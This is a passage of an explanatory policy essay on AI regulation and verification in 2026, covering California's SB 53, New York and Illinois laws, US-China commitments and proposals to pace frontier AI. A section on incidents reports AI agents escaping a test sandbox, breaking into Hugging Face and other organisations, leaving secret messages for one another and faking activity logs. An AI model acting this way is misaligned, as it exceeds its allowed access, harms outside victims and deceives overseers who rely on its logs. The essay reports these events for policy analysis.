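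Some RAND researchers would give up the threats altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States keeps up in AI development, disperses and protects its data centres, and prepares society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces. These plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable.

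Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no country will gain control over the others at a single moment. The faster research of 2026 makes that assumption less safe, though it may still take years for better models to strengthen armies. The plan also calls for knowing as much as possible about China's AI programmes, so it needs much of the same intelligence as MAIM. It can tolerate more mistakes, however, because a government that overestimates its rival will spend too much on defence rather than attack a harmless data centre.

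## What has AI governance done so far without verified safety?

Step 4 of the argument is that effective international regulation must wait until verification catches up. Governments haven't waited to regulate AI at home. California and the European Union have rules in force for the most advanced models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires developers to prove that a model is safe. Rival states have agreed on much less. By December 2026, the United States and China had promised to talk about AI and open a channel for discussing accidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it could build.

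### Rules about procedure

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company has to:

- publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the risk, and then follow that framework;
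- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- let employees who manage these risks report dangers without retaliation.

A catastrophe here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

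The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Officials can check whether a company has a plan, did the assessments it promised, and told the truth about the results, much as a restaurant inspector can check the fridge temperature and cleaning records without proving that no diner will ever fall ill. These checks help only if following the plan makes an accident less likely, and the evidence for that is far weaker for AI safety frameworks than for refrigerating food.

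Procedural rules can still depend on reliable tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which the company believed this one couldn't do. But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and was relying on proxy tests and its experts' judgement.

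OpenAI had written the rule in terms of capability, so the dispute over whether it had kept the rule became a dispute over what its model could do. A state could avoid this by requiring the same safeguards for every model above the computing threshold. Companies would then spend money on safeguards for some harmless models, but a regulator could check compliance without determining how capable each model was.

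New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York adds an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

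Illinois goes further. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that from 2028 large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and explain any deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

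That is accurate in the arms control sense of "verification", but the audits won't establish that a model is safe. A company could pass its audit by following its plan exactly, and its model could still cause a disaster the plan didn't anticipate.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | Does anyone have to prove the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | State emergency office, attorney general | No |
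| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | New office in the state's financial regulator | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus yearly audits, but the safety framework and the audits start only in 2028 | Independent auditors, attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 | Be transparent about models and reduce their risks | The European Commission's AI Office | No |
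| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; offers a review before release | Federal agencies | No |

The designers of California's approach don't regard it as a substitute for better testing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. This reverses step 4, because if companies won't reveal what regulators need to know until a law makes them, waiting for better verification could also delay it.

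### Fines, subpoenas and audits

A company that breaks SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek the fine. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for the larger company.

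Suppose the larger company could earn an extra $30 million by breaking the rules to release a model early. A single California fine wouldn't deter it, even if it was certain to be caught. The maximum EU fine would deter it if the company thought it had more than a 5% chance of paying. In practice, a company might commit several violations at once and would also worry about its reputation. But Illinois's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are also small for companies of this size.

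The power to obtain evidence may matter more than the fines. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can therefore build a case on a false statement or a missing document without a theory of how the model works.

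Authorities can also use older laws. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas (legal orders to provide evidence). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). A company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company being willing to answer questions.

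### Eighteen days in June

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Executive Order 14409 offers developers a voluntary review of their models before release. But in June 2026 the federal government showed that it could also restrict a model very quickly, as a letter from five senators describes (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

On 12 June the Department of Commerce used an export control power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Some trusted partners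 got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the government.

The government acted on some evidence of a weakness, without needing a method for proving models safe. Anthropic couldn't check its users against the rule it received, so it complied by applying a much cruder one. Countries might similarly have to shut down whole data centres to comply with a pause in training.

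The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but objected that nobody outside the negotiations knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet or what it had done to satisfy the department. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell how to avoid the same treatment, and the public can't tell whether the models were any safer on 30 June than on 12 June. The senators also worried that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. A government can regulate without agreed tests, but its decisions will be harder to predict and to challenge.

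### The agents that left the test environment

That summer OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking other computers, and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do either. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test.

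Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility a few days later. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta also revealed unauthorised access by its agents, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier, undisclosed attack on a German website.

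On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, which had been in force for half a year. An accident like this seems to be what a reporting law is for, but the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which happened here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but this excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

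KQED says that this exception covers the test OpenAI was running. The wording is arguably too narrow to cover it, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. In late August the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds like deceiving the developer, although OpenAI could still argue that it didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave the state's view before the report came out.

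The report was possible only because OpenAI gave the investigators access, and they had agreed to limits. They could examine just 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, praised the report but pointed out that it did not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

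Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks it would have covered the incident. He may be right, but annual audits might easily have missed a sandbox failure that happened between them.

In response, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the FTC asked about safety incidents in its subpoenas. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training and after release, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, though Newsom has already signed bills to create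 a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the answers and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during an internal test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment.

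Both laws handled dangerous tests poorly because legislators had worried mainly about models that companies release and had treated testing as a safety measure. Legislators can fix this without better evaluation methods. A rule that developers must report every case of a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer, including during tests, would have covered the Hugging Face case, whatever anyone thought about why the model did it.

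Enforcing such a rule would be harder. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but another victim might not have, and a model that stays inside its developer's network may have no outside victim. KQED asks how often this has happened at companies that kept quiet. Audits and whistleblowers could help answer that, which is probably the best reason for Illinois's audits, even though they won't certify that any model is safe.

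### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Expectations were low before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that the leaders only needed to acknowledge AI endangered both countries. The story, which ABC News published as *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), predicted that any agreement might be superficial but could lead to something larger.

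At the summit, the two governments committed to setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, according to a White House fact sheet cited in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

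Also in November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

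| Commitment | Could another party tell if someone broke it? |
|---|---|
| Hold a US-China dialogue | Yes, since the other side would be missing from the meeting |
| Keep an incident channel open | Yes, by calling and seeing whether anyone answers |
| Use the channel honestly | Only if evidence of the incident comes from elsewhere |
| Involve humans in military decisions | Hardly, without inspecting weapons and command systems |
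| Allow outside testing "where appropriate" | No, because the signers haven't said when it is appropriate |
| Share alerts about serious incidents | Only if the incident comes to light in another way |

The commitments that are easy to check restrict nobody. The promise about military decisions would restrict armies a great deal, but a rival can't see from outside whether an officer approved a strike or merely clicked a button when software told them to. Mittelsteadt tried to solve this problem with a method for tracing a drone's order to fire back to a human. The public accounts of Shenzhen don't mention any inspections.

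The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the model's activity logs. The Hugging Face case suggests that Beijing should ask for logs that the model couldn't have altered.

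### Two readings of the record

On one reading, step 4 is wrong. Governments have passed laws, demanded documents and forced models offline when nobody could verify that a model was safe. They did so despite Trump's warning that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and without any assurance that China would accept similar rules.

The other reading is that governance has gone ahead only where one authority can compel companies to provide evidence. California and the FTC can investigate a company and take it to court. The European Commission can fine a company, evaluate its models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in August in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. No one has such powers over both the US and Chinese governments, so the measures with penalties are all domestic or regional, and the international ones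 depend on goodwill.

The second reading fits the evidence better and is closer to step 4, which was only about international regulation. But a regulator can also have influence beyond its borders. The Commission is able to question two American companies, as it is now doing, because they want to sell their models in Europe. This is a kind of international regulation that needs no treaty, but it gives the Commission little power over a foreign army's laboratory or a company willing to leave the European market. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Together, these gaps leave the AI projects that a rival state would fear most largely outside the rules.

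Legal compulsion has also contributed less than the second reading implies. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack first from the victim, then from a company that spoke voluntarily and the investigators it let in. Subpoenas and information requests came months later. They may prove essential to finding out what OpenAI knew in May, but so far they have mostly followed up on evidence others had already provided.

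Poor verification may not explain the lack of international limits on AI. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any system for checking compliance, so they could have signed an unverified AI treaty if they had wanted one. Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins". A government that thinks this way may refuse limits even if inspectors could enforce them perfectly.

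### Have the rules made anyone safer?

There is very little evidence on whether AI governance has worked so far. California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents escaped, and it did not prevent the attack or require anyone to report it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. This incident alone can't show that the law has failed, since nobody knows how many others it prevented.

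Counting incidents could be misleading too. Suppose AI models break into outside systems 100 times a year and the public hears about 10% of the cases. A new law then halves the break-ins to 50 and raises the share made public to 60%. Known break-ins rise from 10 to 30, so the danger seems to have tripled even though there are half as many break-ins. To measure the real change, researchers would need an estimate of unreported incidents, for example from audits of randomly chosen test records.

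A law that holds companies to their own plans could encourage weaker plans. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a safety index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain red lines. The index doesn't establish that the law caused this, and competition is a more obvious explanation. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a new reason not to make it. This is an argument for California's proposal to set the minimum standards itself.

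Better evidence may start to arrive in 2027. From January, California's emergency office must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. California's Department of Technology will also recommend each year whether to change which models and companies the law covers. The law directs it to favour definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

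## Should verification tools, rules or neither come first?

If the United States and China agreed today to slow AI down, they could start by closing data centres, because inspectors already know how to verify closures. Enforcing any gentler limit would require equipment that exists only as prototypes. Some people therefore want governments to build the equipment before they negotiate, others want a crude limit straight away, and others would leave AI development alone and prepare for the consequences. Much of the dispute is about how precise a rule has to be, because a precise rule does less damage but is harder to check.

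### The price of a precise rule

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 AI chips, each earning its owner $2 an hour. The simplest rule would be to switch everything off. An inspector could check this with an electricity meter, and would probably notice if a few hundred chips started up again. But the owner would lose about $350 million a year.

A more precise rule might ban only research that makes AI more capable. If that research took up 10% of the chips' time, the owner would lose at most $35 million a year. But the chips would be running day and night, so the inspector would have to find out what they were being used for. Two hundred chips doing forbidden research would be easy to notice if the rest of the building were idle, but not if the other 19,800 were running too.

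| Rule | Cost to the owner | What the inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Switch everything off | $350 million a year | That the site uses almost no power |
| Run existing models, train nothing | Depends on how much training the site did | Which models the chips are running |
| Do anything except forbidden research | $35 million a year | What each job is for |

If governments were going to restrict AI anyway, reliable verification tools would save this owner up to $315 million a year. A one-in-ten chance of a year-long restriction would make the tools worth about $30 million in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, so the expected savings at a single large data centre could come close to covering the cost.

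A shutdown is easier to check only at sites that inspectors know about. A hidden project with 5,000 chips gains a bigger advantage under a shutdown than under a rule that lets legal research continue, because it is the only project still making progress. The same is true in Coe and Vaynman's comparison of nuclear limits, where a few hidden bombs matter most when a treaty allows none. So a crude rule such as a shutdown needs less equipment in declared data centres but better intelligence about everywhere else.

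### Building the tools first

The best-known request for tools is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies. The blog thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes more automated.

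The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan points out, and they don't propose a limit or say what would justify one. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later. Their modest request probably helped attract signatures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 by early August, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

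One signatory from Google DeepMind, who goes by Xerxes, argues that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Until they can, Xerxes concludes, the world needs a way to slow down together. This reverses step 4 of the argument by treating the lack of verified safety as a reason to prepare international limits rather than wait.

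Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is far too mild. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he says, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubts that "security measures" or "oversight" could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agrees that the wording is vague but defends it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. The vagueness is still a problem, because engineers can't design a monitor until somebody decides what it should detect.

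IFP has a more specific proposal, in which governments would choose thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. They would encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff towards safety research or serving customers. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies doing this yet. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would decide what the tools need to verify, pay engineers to develop them and share hardware for testing, since a single rack of advanced AI hardware can cost more than $3 million.

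The consortium would also run prize competitions. Some would pay anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as working out from power readings what kind of job a chip is running. In a more ambitious contest, each team would get its own small cluster and sign mock treaties with the others. Teams could win prizes by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. This contest could produce realistic detection rates, which Amodo hasn't given for its prototypes. Finally, the consortium would build a complete data centre that rivals could verify, and let intelligence agencies try to defeat the verification.

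IFP warns that without better verification tools, a reliable agreement would require intrusive inspections or shutdowns, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. That is a good reason to build the tools, but they may not arrive in time. IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people in the world working on the technology. Harack and colleagues thought regulating data centres would become possible after five years of serious effort, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028.

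IFP also proposes preparing for an early deal. It wants US intelligence agencies to learn where rivals keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, because the agencies may have to judge compliance before the new equipment is ready. This makes the plan safer, but IFP is accepting that governments may have to agree on rules before they have good tools.

### A crude limit now

MIRI would prefer a strict agreement as soon as governments are willing to sign one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include a full draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce these limits:

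| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

People could keep using existing models, but the ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. It would have stopped DeepSeek from training R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand such chips about 29 days, while eight chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 36 days. Inspectors can't search the world for every group of eight chips, so the coalition would control the chips themselves. It would locate existing ones and move them to monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check whether they were training new models or running old ones. It would combine supply records, power data, intelligence,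 whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Scher and colleagues make a strong argument that waiting for better tools can make verification harder, because more countries may learn to make advanced chips and new AI methods may need fewer of them. A government that spends five years perfecting its monitors could find that rivals no longer need anything the monitors can detect.

Acting early would require major sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, surrender the US lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think fewer than there would be without it. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on the danger being extreme. They consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and think the real chance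 is higher. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would have little reason to accept the agreement.

The draft's low thresholds would also become less effective as training grows more efficient. IFP estimates that training efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what now takes 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But researchers can come up with ideas without using any chips, and existing models can help develop them. The research ban, which would keep the compute limit useful, is therefore among the hardest parts of the agreement to verify.

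A milder treaty would let some large training runs go ahead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers would have their models, information security and management audited. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could adopt some of these measures immediately and refine the rest as research progressed.

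The compute threshold would be relatively easy to check, but it is unclear where to set it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Some experts want to revise such thresholds every couple of months, which under a treaty would require a standing body with the power to change them.

Above the threshold, the institutes would have to decide which risks are acceptable, and tests can't yet certify that a model is safe. The outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove safety, hardly any powerful model could pass, so the treaty would work much like MIRI's ban. If the institutes had to prove danger, they would allow models whose dangers their tests missed. Scholefield and colleagues describe one suggestion for stronger proof of danger, a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to a model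 could create a biological weapon. The results might persuade a sceptical government, but each trial would cover only one danger.

So the conditional treaty still faces the difficulty of verifying safety, but only for a few large models. It also gives someone the authority to act under uncertainty, as domestic regulators already do. Rivals could accept this only if they trusted the institutes or if each had a veto over large training runs. A hostile government could use that veto to hold up its rival's work.

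### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two governments agree on when to slow AI down instead of arguing about how fast it should move. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks that Washington and Beijing will not soon agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight.

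The pact would list early warning signs, which might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or cyber skills, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause steps they had specified beforehand. This avoids imposing a permanent speed limit or waiting until a catastrophe proves that one was necessary.

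However, a rival can see very few of these signs from outside. A jump in computing may show up in chip purchases or electricity use, but only the developer knows how much research its models are doing. Even an auditor with confidential access may be unsure, as METR was at Anthropic. A company also has a reason not to run the test if it thinks a bad result would stop its work. Wagman recognises part of the problem, noting that evaluators inside companies don't tell one government what is happening in the other's laboratories.

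She replies that perfect verification is impossible anyway, and that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, for compliance to make sense. Gan's model of a pause supports this, although in the model a government that cheated anyway would usually succeed.

Once a slowdown begins, each government also has to check that the other is complying, which is the same task as enforcing any other limit. If the verification tools aren't ready, then in the middle of an emergency the two countries will have to switch off data centres or take each other's word for it. Agreed warning signs would help governments decide when to act, but would not let them postpone the work on verification.

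### Starting at home

A government can slow down its own companies without a rival's permission. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States might do well to begin with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad. Courts and regulators can enforce such rules without new equipment. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can check.

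Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he was also calling for laws that set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

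The obvious objection to slowing American AI progress is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. IFP gives the reply some support, citing an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add about seven months to the US lead. But that lead is only about eight months. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping the computing for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. If only American companies obeyed the cap, Chinese companies could overtake them unless the cap also slowed Chinese progress by at least four months. Dean and Larsen think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put stronger measures in place.

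Companies could also coordinate without waiting for a law. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of the three strongest state AI laws urge the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

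Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. Altman, at least in public, accepts the principle behind this objection. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he wants the government to have the tools for pacing and the power to decide when to use them. This is sensible because a company that controlled the monitoring could hide its own violations or exaggerate its rivals'.

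### Leaving development alone

The US government has so far shown little interest in limiting AI. After Donald Trump gathered technology executives at the White House in September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

Some industry leaders think restrictions are themselves dangerous. Axios reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg worry about a few companies or governments controlling powerful AI. Huang promoted an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The letter's supporters argue that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in such models, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that only its owner sees. This is a reasonable argument for letting independent experts inspect models, but it doesn't show that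 unlimited development is safe. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model if someone discovers a dangerous use for it.

Other sceptics doubt that limits would work. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that arms control based on counting and capping weapons doesn't suit AI. It is right about models, which people can copy in minutes. Chips are much easier to count, but a cap on chips, unlike one on missiles, has to keep changing because more efficient training lets the same chips produce more capable models.

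In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will keep improving quickly but expect people and organisations to adapt to it more slowly. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience has a big advantage over a treaty, because a country can patch its software or stockpile medicines without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same.

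It can also reduce the need for limits. IFP argues that if computer systems had been more secure, the US government would not have needed to restrict Anthropic's Mythos model. But time may be short. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have models with Mythos's capabilities by the end of 2026, and estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. An attacker can plan an outbreak more cheaply and quickly than a government can build factories for vaccines and air-cleaning equipment, and IFP expects AI to speed up the attacker's work more than the defender's. Better passwords and vaccines also wouldn't be enough against a rival with a decisive superintelligence, if one is possible. So resilience is worth paying for under any of these plans, but someone who fears loss of control has good reason to want limits too.

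### The view from Beijing

Most of these proposals are American, and some would look threatening in China. Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". IFP wants to prepare verification measures with China, but in the same report it recommends tighter controls that could increase the American advantage in computing from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. IFP thinks a longer lead would give the United States more leverage and make it easier to spend time on safety.

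Chinese critics have called pacing a Cold War tactic. Their suspicion is understandable, because a country that is behind loses more from a freeze than one that is ahead, and the freeze would look even worse if the leader kept tightening its chip controls. The United States has a security argument for those controls, but it can't expect China to see them as neutral preparation for mutual restraint.

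Better tools wouldn't remove that conflict, but they might make a fair bargain easier to write. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing asks for proof rather than promises, the same demand American officials make of China. If inspectors could show that American companies had slowed down, China would have less reason to treat the proposal as a trick. China might also ask for some chips in return, since monitored chips would be less risky to sell.

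It matters who builds the verification tools. A Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a sealed monitor that American intelligence agencies had helped to test, and vice versa. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Another possibility is to involve a third country, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia. An American consortium could make a useful start, but if it finalized the design before Chinese engineers had a chance to try to break it, the design work would have to start again.

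### Does political will come first?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. David (in Somerville) argues that inventing a better power meter could help even if political will is the real obstacle, because tools that let data centres stay open would make a treaty less burdensome and therefore more likely.

The nuclear test ban supports only part of this. The Group of Scientific Experts' work gave governments a treaty they could check, but the US Senate still didn't ratify it.

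In 2026, an accident did more to change people's minds than any invention. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, in a month when no verification tool had suddenly improved. Nolan reports that the incident caused widespread alarm in the laboratories, and Amodei gives the hack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

Public pressure could produce crude limits even without a treaty. IFP notes that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres and that fourteen states are considering moratoria. Most Americans in a recent Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area. People object to data centres for many reasons besides safety, but a frightened government might find it easier to extend an existing ban than to write a precise rule.

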